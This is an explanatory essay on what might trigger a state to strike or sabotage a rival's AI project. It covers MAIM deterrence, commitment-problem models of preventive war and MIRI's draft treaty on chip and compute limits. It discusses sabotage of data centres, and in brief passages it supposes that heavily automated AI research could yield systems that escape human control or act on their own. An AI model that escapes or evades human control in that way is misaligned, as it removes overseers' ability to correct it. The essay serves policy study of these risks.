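# What Would Trigger a Strike on a Rival's AI Project

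## The problem facing a state that is behind

A country that is behind in artificial intelligence (AI) may fear that a rival will soon be far enough ahead to disable the country's defences. Strategists and AI researchers disagree about whether such a country would attack the rival's AI programme before then, by sabotage or open force, and about what it would have to observe before attacking. Their debate draws on older theories about why states start wars when they expect to grow weaker. It applies most directly to the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI.

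In a hypothetical case, the intelligence service of the state that is behind reports that a rival laboratory's models now do most of its research. People still choose the goals and approve the results, but the models write the code, run the experiments and suggest the next ones. The service trusts its source, but it cannot tell how much faster the work is going or where it will lead. The government has to decide whether the models are a better software tool or a sign that it has only a few months left to act.

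### Leader, trailing state and disabling advantage

The leader is the state with the most capable AI, and a trailing state is a rival behind it. A trailing state fears that the leader will gain a disabling advantage, a lead so large that the leader could cripple a rival's defences or AI programme without suffering unacceptable harm in return.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. Burdette and Demelash (2025) use a similar definition in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be quick or slow. A slow one would give states and societies time to adapt, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

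Automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI with little or no human labour, could let a rival pull ahead quickly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the fully autonomous form "intelligence recursion" and distinguishes it from research that people do with AI's help. The paper gives the example of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. With 10,000 copies of it, a laboratory would have a vast research staff that never stops working. Even a tenfold overall speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year. The laboratory in the hypothetical case is hard to classify because its models do "most" of the research. That could mean a modest gain in productivity, if the work people still do holds up everything else, or a process that is weeks away from running without them.

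Faster research does not disable a rival until it produces something usable. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a cyberweapon that destroys a state's critical infrastructure all at once, sensors that locate nuclear submarines, or missile defences that remove an enemy's ability to strike back. It is doubtful that anyone could get that far. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require several demanding technical conditions to hold. They also recognise that these obstacles may not do much to reduce the risk of war, because a trailing state could take extreme measures against a technically impossible advantage if it believed the advantage was real.

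### Preemption and prevention

A preemptive strike aims to stop an attack that the striking state believes is imminent, while a preventive strike aims to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later. In *Preventive War*, Levy (2011) distinguishes the two by motive. A state that preempts does not want a war but thinks one is coming and wants the advantage of moving first, whereas a state that acts preventively would rather fight now because it expects to be weaker later. Levy quotes Bismarck, who likened preventive war to suicide for fear of death. The usual example of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, at the start of the Six-Day War, and a standard example of prevention is Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981.

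An AI project fits neither description well. Training a model injures nobody, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. On that view, a strike on a data centre would be early even for a preventive strike. But while a rival can watch a state build most weapons, deploy them and then prepare to use them, AI may offer no such sequence to watch. If superintelligence produced a disabling advantage within weeks, the trailing state might lose its means of responding at about the time it learned that it needed them, so its last chance to act could come while the project still looked like research.

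Writers on AI conflict do not always distinguish preventive from preemptive attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues write of "preventive sabotage" in one place and of a project "vulnerable to preemptive attack" in another. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, warns of "pre-emptive war" against a country approaching superintelligence, but such a war would be preventive by Levy's definitions.

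The closest precedents are probably what Levy calls step-level increases in power, where a rival's strength jumps instead of growing gradually. The clearest example is a rival crossing the nuclear threshold. An older example is the Trans-Siberian railway. Japan went to war with Russia in 1904 partly because it expected the finished line to let Russia project much more force into East Asia. Outsiders can follow a railway's route and completion date, but they may find an AI project's progress harder to follow. Levy also suggests that speed matters in its own right, because a fast shift leaves the declining state less time to arm, find allies or reach an accommodation. Levy noted that nobody had yet explored which kinds of shift, including technological breakthroughs, frighten states most.

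### Why a promise may not settle the matter

War destroys things that both states value, so there should be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) identified the commitment problem as one reason states miss such settlements. No higher authority can make states keep their word, so a settlement fails if one side will later have both the power and the incentive to break it and the other side can foresee this. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power has to be before this problem leads to war.

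Suppose that the leader and the trailing state divide benefits worth 100 a year. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of winning and taking all the benefits from then on, but the fighting would permanently destroy a fifth of them. War is then worth 40 a year to each state (half of 80), so both would do better under any division that gives each more than 40.

Now suppose the leader's AI will raise its chance of winning to 90 per cent from next year. The leader could then expect 72 a year from fighting (90 per cent of 80), so it would accept no less, leaving the trailing state at most 28. The trailing state does better by fighting this year, when it can expect 40 a year. The leader could offer it the whole 100 for the current year to prevent war, but a trailing state that looks more than six years ahead would still do better by fighting. A permanent split of 55 to 45 would leave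 both better off than war, but the trailing state has no reason to believe it would last, because next year the leader could break the agreement and demand 72.

In Powell's notation, *d* is the share that fighting destroys and Δ is the rise in the stronger side's chance of winning. A declining state that cares enough about the future is sure to prefer fighting when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

In the example, Δ is 0.4 and *d* is 0.2, so the left side is 0.32 and the condition holds. If the leader's chances rose only to 60 per cent, the left side would be 0.08 and the two states could reach a deal. The dividing line is a rise to 75 per cent.

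The damage a war would do matters as much as the size of the shift. If war destroyed half of everything at stake, a strike would make sense only if Δ were greater than 1, which is impossible for a change in a probability. The reasoning that favours a strike when war would do little damage therefore rules one out when war would mean a certain nuclear exchange. If nuclear war is only a risk, the expected damage is lower and a strike may still make sense. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States accepted such a risk in the Cuban missile crisis.

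Powell's condition applies only roughly to AI. It assumes that both states know how large the shift will be and when it will come. The government in the hypothetical case knows neither, so it needs any trigger to provide, in effect, an estimate of Δ. The model also treats war as a single contest that settles everything, whereas a strike on an AI project might set the leader back by a few months. According to Levy, whether a limited strike is worth its risks depends partly on how long the target would need to rebuild.

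In Fearon's account, a declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect the rival to attack. Before 1914, Russia's growing power alarmed German leaders. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, at the expense of Germany's fragile ally Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised to hold back, but nothing would have bound it to that promise later. Fearon claims only that this logic made Berlin more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself.

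AI makes such promises even harder to believe, for reasons Patell and Guest set out. A penalty that would deter a leader today may look trivial to the same country once AI has made it far richer and stronger. The people in charge may be replaced, or change their minds as dominance comes within reach. Yet Patell and Guest think reassurance becomes more feasible if the trailing state has realistic doubts about whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the leader is on course for one, and whether the leader would want to use it. Fearon mentions that the rising state could also give away or limit some sources of its new strength. With AI, that could mean sharing models or limiting its chips.

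### What a trigger would have to do

A trigger is an observable event that a state treats as sufficient reason to act against a rival's AI project. It becomes a red line when the state warns the rival that it will act if the event occurs. Such warnings are part of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

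The debate offers three main candidates:

- Automated AI research: evidence that a rival's AI systems have taken over the work of building their successors.
- A surge in computing power: a sudden growth in the chips and data centres that a rival uses to train and run AI.
- A declared superintelligence project: an open, state-backed drive to get there first, resembling the "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI that a US congressional commission recommended in 2024.

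A good trigger meets four tests. It should appear before the danger does, or the state will fail to act on a real threat. It should rarely appear without the danger, or the state will attack a project that would never have threatened it. Outsiders should be able to see it. It should also leave time to act, including time for the government to check the evidence and try diplomacy first.

These requirements conflict. A government that sets an earlier trigger gains time, but more projects that come to nothing will meet it. The most visible events may also be the least informative. According to the LessWrong essay, outsiders can estimate data-centre capacity from satellite images and public information, but it is far harder for them to learn what algorithms are running inside or what the resulting AI can do. Fearon stresses that states have incentives to misrepresent their strength, and a leader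 that expects a certain discovery to provoke an attack has a strong reason to hide it.

### Where the United States and China stand

In late 2026 the United States leads China on most measures, by a matter of months. The German broadcaster DW says China once lagged by as much as five years. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see.

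How far China is behind depends a good deal on the measure. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), published by a state-run newspaper, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, though a few points on a test can take many months to make up. But in the most recent estimate, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on 27 November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, under pressure from export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

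CAISI's April comparison covers only models that companies have released to the public, and a trailing state has at least as much reason to worry about unreleased ones. The gap after automation is also hard to predict from today's gap. If a leader eight months ahead achieved the tenfold speedup that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, and the trailing state continued at its old pace, the trailing state would be more than nine years behind after one year, measured at that old pace.

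## The view that automated AI research should be the trigger

Some strategists think that a trailing state should tolerate nearly everything a rival does in AI until the rival automates AI research, because automation could stretch a lead of months into one of years. This trigger would come late, so the leader could first buy chips, build data centres and release better models without provoking an attack.

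The best-known version of this view is MAIM, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies data for training models.

### How MAIM would work

MAIM is based on the prediction that once AI systems can do all the work of building their successors, each generation will build a better one until the result is superintelligence. The state that owns it would then have sole use of scientists and engineers better than any human. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, argues that the danger lies less in any one weapon than in how fast such a state could invent new ones, so a rival who found a defence against one would soon face another.

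A trailing state that believes this has no reason to wait for the end of the process. Promises would not reassure it either. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, Russia would not be reassured if the United States promised to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. But the trailing state can threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and the leading state has less reason to start a project it expects to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this threat believable because the most advanced AI depends on huge data centres and fragile supply chains, which would be slow and costly to protect.

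The possible responses escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to signal which situations would bring the more severe responses, and to begin with milder ones so that a rival can see their alarm growing. They also want talks about red lines, ways for each side to verify what the other is doing, and restraint in fortifying AI projects, because a rival could read heavy fortification as preparation for a bid for dominance.

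The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side dares to attack because the other would survive to strike back. Under MAIM, however, states would respond before the harm occurs. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, although by Levy's definitions both are prevention. They also intend MAIM to be shorter-lived, holding off the most destabilising projects for some years until states can move to an arrangement that they can verify.

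One objection is that the threat gives its target no reason to comply. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, point out that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having a rival sabotage it, so it may as well continue and risk sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can change how a state pursues AI even if the state does not stop. Their reply is a good argument for a narrow trigger. Restraint gains the leading state nothing if any advanced AI would provoke sabotage, but if only full automation would, that state can keep people in charge of its research and give up some speed while keeping most of AI's benefits.

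Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that states will behave this way and also recommend it. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), separates the two claims in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence. The prediction is that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone, because threats or acts of sabotage will stop it. The recommendation is that the United States and China should advance slowly together under a continuing threat of sabotage, as the safest likely route. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the LessWrong post that announced the proposal, complained that it presented a desired outcome as inevitable.

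If MAIM is a prediction, the trigger is whatever frightens Beijing or Washington enough to act, and strategists cannot choose it for them. But if MAIM is a recommendation, both states could adopt automated research as the trigger by convention, because that would serve them better than having no convention.

The prediction has some theoretical support. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. In the model, the United States and China sabotage each other, although both economies would have grown more if they had cooperated. This result depends on the payoffs the author assigned. In the simplest version, both sides choose at once in a single round, so neither waits for anything to happen before sabotaging the other. The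 model helps to explain why rivals might want to sabotage each other's projects, but it gives no reason to think they would wait until research was automated.

### Why the line falls at full automation

AI-assisted research is too common to serve as a trigger. Every serious AI laboratory uses AI to write code and analyse results, so a state that treated this as a threat would have to threaten all of them, even though its own laboratories use AI in the same way.

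Full automation also promises a much larger gain in speed than assistance does. Suppose that AI does its part of the research 100 times as fast as people would, the pace in Hendrycks and colleagues' example, and that the rest of the work has to wait while people do theirs. If *a* is the share of the work that AI does, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/100)

When AI does half the work, research goes only about twice as fast, because people still take as long as before to do the other half. Research goes about nine times as fast when AI does 90 per cent of the work, about 50 times as fast at 99 per cent, and 100 times as fast at 100 per cent. Automating the last few tasks therefore speeds up research far more than automating the first few.

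Once a rival fully automates AI research, a small gap in time could become a large gap in power. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had doubted that the United States or China would pull far ahead, since the two were only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state with fully automated research could leap forward from such a position. They add that most leading AI companies are planning for this. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that AI's help in building smarter AI could turn a temporary lead into a durable one, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has discussed fitting a decade of research into a year or a month. The companies may be wrong, but Hendrycks and Khoja think no state can rely on that for its security.

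In Powell's terms, the expected shift in power, Δ, could stay small while people still set the pace of AI research, then rise steeply once that research is automated. A small shift makes a settlement possible, so a state that attacked before automation might start an avoidable war.

Full automation is also a choice that a government or company makes, and a threat can influence that choice. A general level of ability, such as matching human experts, might appear unexpectedly in a model trained for ordinary purposes. Someone would still have to decide to put thousands of copies of that model to work on its successor with nobody directing them.

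Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that AI systems with wide freedom to design their successors and very little human supervision may produce systems that escape everyone's control. That risk would give even the leader's allies grounds for alarm, so a trailing state might find more support abroad by objecting to full automation than by objecting to the leader's growing strength.

The main weakness of this line is that a trailing state that applied the definition of fully autonomous research literally could miss the threat it was watching for. By the same arithmetic that favours the line, a laboratory could come close to the tenfold speedup that worries Hendrycks and colleagues while people still did a tenth of the work. In the previous section's hypothetical case, where the models do "most" of the research, the speedup could be twofold or 50-fold, and either way the research would not count as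 fully autonomous, because people still have the final say.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with seven conditions that they think make nuclear deterrence work. They grant, for the sake of argument, that AI would lead to world domination if nobody interfered.

| Condition for nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney's assessment of AI |
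|---|---|
| A clear red line | Missing: no step in AI development is as unmistakable as a nuclear attack |
| Attacks that the victim can see coming | Missing: a state could hide a project, and rivals could misjudge one they can see |
| An attacker that the victim can identify | Missing: AI could imitate another country's methods |
| Forces that survive a first strike | Uncertain: nobody knows what an attack with advanced AI would do |
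| Retaliation that succeeds | Uncertain: sabotage could fail, or the target could rebuild |
| Weapons that stay under control | Uncertain: advanced AI might act on its own |
| A shared understanding of the situation | Missing: governments do not yet think in MAIM's terms |

Some of the differences in the table matter less than they seem to. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that MAIM does not rely on retaliation, so a trailing state does not need forces that would survive a first strike. They also argue that it doesn't matter whether the leader can identify the saboteur, because the prospect of losing the project would itself deter the leader. Both replies are fair, but they don't resolve whether sabotage would succeed or where the red line lies.

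Wildeford and Delaney criticize the red line because AI has a "salami slicing problem". If a rival would go to war to stop a state from getting something, the state can get it in steps that are each too small to justify a war. A missile launch is a single event with a clear meaning. But if the United States moves towards superintelligence through a long series of better models, China has no obvious point at which to say that the next model is too much.

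However, a nuclear attack may be the wrong comparison. MAIM would deter states from acquiring a technology, whereas nuclear deterrence keeps them from using weapons they already have. In a footnote, Wildeford and Delaney mention the closer parallel, which is the red line against building nuclear weapons at all. It applies to countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise as nuclear powers, and Wildeford and Delaney think it is also clear and visible.

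Iran's nuclear programme suggests that states can draw a line across a gradual process if they have something to measure. Iran enriched uranium to higher levels in stages over many years, and governments disagreed about how close it was to a bomb. But inspectors can measure enrichment as a percentage, and uranium is usually considered weapons-grade at 90 per cent. There is no agreed unit for the share of a laboratory's research that its AI does.

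In a reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, one of MAIM's defenders named fully automated research by a fleet of thousands of AIs as the line that would trigger a strike. The defender predicted that this research would probably last for months and that rivals could detect it. Whether they could is a separate question, but Wildeford and Delaney go too far if they mean that the proposal contains no line at all. They are right that the line is imprecise, because research becomes fully automated only at the end of a gradual process.

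### Whether a vague line can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that the United States would respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure. They have not said exactly how destructive, yet no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. Courts similarly hold people to a standard of "reasonable" conduct without listing every unreasonable act. If states misunderstand each other, Hendrycks and Khoja expect continuing talks to narrow the difference. If talks fail, an early and limited response can show a rival that it has crossed a line.

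A vague trigger, such as research that people no longer meaningfully direct, would have the advantage of being harder to evade. If the leader knew that its rival would act only against research with no human involvement, a laboratory could keep one person to approve each experiment and claim that the AI was only assisting.

The power grid is still a poor guide to gradual research. An attack on a grid is one deliberate decision with a result the victim can see, and a state that wants to stay safe gives up very little by leaving the grid alone. Automating a laboratory takes many small decisions, each with an ordinary commercial reason. Suppose it takes 30 steps, each with a separate 2 per cent risk of provoking a rival. No single step looks reckless, but a laboratory that takes all 30 runs a risk of about 45 per cent. A laboratory that stops will also lose ground, because its competitors will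 carry on. Company managers may be the ones deciding on each step, while the threat is aimed at their government.

Legal standards depend on institutions that rival states lack. Drivers can learn what counts as reasonable from a long record of cases, and a court decides whether a particular driver fell short. A trailing state would have to judge for itself whether its rival had violated the standard, with no precedents, and a wrong judgment could start a war. It would also have to judge from a forecast, whereas courts usually rule after the harm, when they can examine what happened.

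Early, limited responses could supply some of the missing precedents, but only if the target recognises them as responses. This is a difficulty for Hendrycks and Khoja, who also argue that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it. A laboratory that blames a failed training run on a software fault learns nothing about its rival's red line, and it learns little more if it suspects sabotage but does not know who was behind it or why. A state that wanted to reveal its red line would have to admit responsibility, at least in private, and would then face retaliation that secrecy might have prevented.

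The American threat also undermines MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, as a reason for China to hesitate before sabotaging an American AI project. China could not be sure that the United States would treat a data centre differently from a power station, so if vague threats protect power grids, they may also protect AI projects.

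In a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the risk comes largely from the long period before AGI in which the state of the technology is unclear, because this makes miscalculation more likely. Kreps is concerned with uncertainty about the technology, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja defend vagueness about the threat. Automated research would involve both, because the leader would not know how far it could go before provoking a strike, and the trailing state would not know how far the leader had gone. Vague threats probably work best when the facts are clear, as they are when a power grid fails.

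Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat to sabotage "AGI" would be too empty to shape a rival's expectations. They also concede that full automation might come too close to superintelligence to be a useful trigger, as another critic, David Abecassis, believes. They expect months or years between the two, but if the interval proves shorter, they think the transparency measures in MAIM could help states enforce earlier lines. Those measures would also improve a trigger set at full automation, by giving both sides something to measure. Without them, a leader facing a vague threat against automated research would have to guess how its rival will interpret evidence that the leader cannot see.

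### Stokes and the state "on the cusp" of AGI

Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), uses AGI as its threshold, which Hendrycks and Khoja reject as too empty. Stokes is deputy director of the Indo-Pacific Security Program at CNAS, a Washington think tank, and worked on national security in the Obama administration. Discussions of MAIM usually assume that the United States is the leader, but Stokes also considers a surprise Chinese breakthrough that would put the United States behind.

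Stokes describes four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. A trigger would matter most in the second phase, because the trailing state can still hope to prevent its rival from getting AGI. According to the South China Morning Post, Stokes wants the US government to consider the feasibility of measures ranging from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes on Chinese data centres, including preventive strikes before China has AGI. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes's suggestion that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Stokes also tells planners to weigh the risk that strikes would lead to a general war.

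Stokes supposes for the sake of the analysis that AGI is imminent or already exists, but declines to judge whether or when it will emerge. Wilkins is therefore wrong to write that Stokes assumes AGI to be inevitable. Stokes's approach is a reasonable way to study the consequences of AGI, but it leaves out the trailing state's hardest problem, which is that a real government would have to find out whether AGI is close and might be wrong.

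Stokes admits that the phases may blur together if AGI is neither discrete nor observable. An American government could not then tell when China had reached the cusp, and would face the same salami slicing that Wildeford and Delaney describe for China. Stokes also doubts that AGI would bring dominance by itself. Its owner would have to find valuable tasks that it could do at a reasonable cost and turn the results into wealth and power, which might sometimes be unworkable. A strike at the cusp would therefore rest on two uncertain predictions, that AGI was about to arrive and that China could turn it into a disabling advantage. On this reasoning, AGI is a weaker trigger than automated research, which at least directly affects how fast a rival will improve.

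Stokes's formal recommendations are more cautious than the headlines about bombing. One is to develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds for the most advanced systems. Performance thresholds are useful because evaluators can measure what a model can do, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's model. But they can't tell from a test score whether the model's owner has set thousands of copies to work on building the next one.

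Stokes also recommends a scenario exercise to examine when and how Washington might try to block a Chinese AGI effort. The exercise could show whether officials who read the same intelligence would agree that it was time to act. If they disagreed, China could hardly be expected to know what would provoke them. Stokes recommends diplomatic channels with China too, and notes that the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on talks like these to clarify vague lines.

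According to the South China Morning Post, Stokes said at an online event on 3 September 2026 that agencies including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. Stokes compared this to how policymakers once learned about nuclear weapons and then worked back from the science to policy.

The same method could lead to an earlier trigger. Suppose full automation would lead to superintelligence in six months, and analysts needed three months of evidence to recommend force. The government would have three months left for diplomacy and a decision. If the analysts needed six months, the trigger would have to be something that happens before a rival automates its research.

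## The view that the trigger must come earlier, at chips and data centres

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, think that a state would wait too long if it waited for a rival to automate its AI research. They would set the trigger earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips and the data centres that bring thousands of those chips together. Outsiders can see both long before a rival automates its research, but limits on them would also stop a great deal of AI that threatens nobody.

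The idea goes back to a 2023 article in *TIME* magazine by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and a cap on computing power that would fall as training methods improved. The trigger for a strike would be a country outside the agreement building a cluster of AI chips, whatever it meant to do with them. Other governments should then, he wrote, "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of a nuclear exchange.

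MIRI's researchers expect a superintelligence built with present methods to escape human control and probably kill everyone. This worries them more than one state overpowering another, so it matters little to them which country builds it first. A trailing state that fears only its rival's strength can still use their reasoning about which red lines are enforceable, but it has less reason to accept the sacrifices they would accept.

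### Seven conditions for a working threat

David Abecassis made the case against a red line at automated research in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), part of a series whose authors speak for themselves and not for the whole institute. On this account, a threat deters only if it meets seven conditions:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The threatening state can monitor the line.
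3. The threatening state can communicate the line clearly.
4. The rival believes that the threatening state is able to carry out the threat.
5. The rival believes that the threatening state is willing to carry it out.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival stands to gain.
7. The rival takes costs and benefits into account.

Abecassis illustrates the framework with American efforts to deter China from invading Taiwan. That red line is easy to work with because an invasion would require a large attack, which other countries would see. China also knows what the United States means by an invasion, even though the United States has not promised a particular response.

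Automated research is much harder to separate from other AI development. The trailing state wants to prevent a capability that upsets the balance of power, and a rival might come close to that capability without fully automating its laboratories. AI models improve at many things at once, so a company that trains a model to write better software also gets one that is better at AI research. The company can then improve the model after the main training run, with further tuning or with tools that let the model work alone for longer.

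Monitoring is no easier. Abecassis points out that developers cannot predict how good their own next model will be at finding flaws in software. A foreign government has to judge the same models from a distance, partly through spies who report what the engineers believe. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that a system of mutual sabotage threats needs security at the leading laboratories to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for a rival state to see in. If a laboratory improved its security, even for ordinary reasons, the rival could no longer tell whether the red line had been crossed.

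A state could try to solve this by moving the line back a little, from running automated research to building models capable of it. But it would then struggle to tell its rival what was forbidden. Because abilities arrive together, the warning would have to cover almost any leading model that was good at programming. That would conflict with MAIM's aim of letting both sides keep the benefits of AI. The rival would also start each training run without knowing whether the resulting model would cross the line, so it could cross it by accident even while trying to comply.

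Abecassis also doubts the threat. In war games about AI, the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing more slowly. Abecassis had yet to see sabotage or even military strikes halt a project in these games, though they are a small sample. A delay matters little to a state that could gain permanent dominance, so the trailing state would probably have to threaten targets unrelated to AI too. That raises the risk of a wider war and makes the threat harder to believe. It is less clear how a rival would respond, since a cautious government might drop a project it expected to lose, while a frightened one might take risks it would normally refuse.

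### The short distance to a breakout

In arms control, a breakout is a rapid move from permitted activity to a forbidden weapon, and other states want it to take long enough for them to react. Abecassis thinks that a line at automated research leaves almost no distance between an accepted use, such as AI that develops software by itself, and a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. The same models could do both kinds of work on the same chips. A government that chose to automate its research would only be giving its models a different task, so it might have nothing new to build and nothing for a satellite to photograph.

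Abecassis fears that rivals might then have no time to respond, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja expect the step to superintelligence to take months or years. Even months or years would help only if the trailing state noticed the switch promptly, and it could not know in advance how long it had.

### The circularity objection

A state that threatens sabotage over automated research has to know when the research has begun. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that it could use the threat to demand inspections instead of relying on spies. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because the threat is credible only if the state can tell when its rival has begun, and it needs the inspections to tell.

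Abecassis suggests one solution: the state could try to get the information by threatening a target it can already find, such as a harmless AI project or something unrelated to AI. This would be close to blackmail. It seems to have no precedent, the rival would have good reason to resist, and the state would have to check very carefully anything it was told.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the process can start without inspections. States already spy on one another and can already sabotage data centres. They are unlikely to accept verification without a strong reason, and the danger of sabotage would provide one. This makes the problem less circular, since a threat can have some force even when the state making it sees only part of what is happening. A leading state that is keeping to the rules might even invite inspectors in, to avoid an attack based on a mistake. But if intelligence is poor,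 it could hold back and be sabotaged anyway, which makes holding back less attractive. Without inspections, states can see buildings and equipment most reliably, so the first threats that worked would probably concern hardware.

### Moving the line to hardware

Abecassis draws the same conclusion and suggests red lines on making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. This would change the purpose of the threat, because MAIM is meant to steer states away from the most dangerous ways of developing advanced AI, whereas red lines on hardware would stop them from developing it at all.

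MIRI's researchers turned the idea into a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The researchers focused on hardware because the most capable models need thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can supply. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

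The draft measures the size of a training run in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps, and measures chips against the H100, an Nvidia processor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Activity | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
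| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Keeping chips with more computing power than 16 H100s in one cluster | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a hidden cluster just under the size limit would be too slow for a banned run. Larger clusters are easier to find. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power draw, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

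But counting chips is not enough. At the same rate of work, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the banned threshold in about three hours. The draft lets such data centres stay open so people can keep using existing models, so a short breakout would again be possible unless somebody monitored what the chips were doing. Scher and colleagues therefore give members 120 days to declare their large clusters and bring them under monitoring. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve each run in the monitored range, on site, after reviewing its code and data. Cameras and power readings would help confirm that chips were doing only permitted work, and operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check. Inspectors could also slow the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model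 does.

Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the industry that makes them. A country might then need a decade or more to break out, but the world would lose the AI it already has. They settled for monitoring chip factories, with possible caps on yearly production to prevent stockpiling.

Members would agree to inspections when they joined, so nobody would have to threaten them into it. This avoids the circular problem Abecassis found in MAIM, but only for states that consent.

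The draft also restricts research on more efficient training methods and better AI chips, to keep its computing thresholds useful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a laboratory could train it without telling anyone. This weakens the case for hardware as a simple trigger. The restricted research can also be much harder to see than a data centre, and Scher and colleagues admit that a small group with ordinary computers might pursue a new approach to AI unnoticed.

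### Article XII and "Protective Actions"

Article XII of the draft allows members to use force, in what it calls "Protective Actions", on credible evidence that any state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to develop superintelligence or is about to try. Intentions are hard to prove, but the draft presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence. A secret training run of more than 10²⁴ operations would therefore be enough to permit force.

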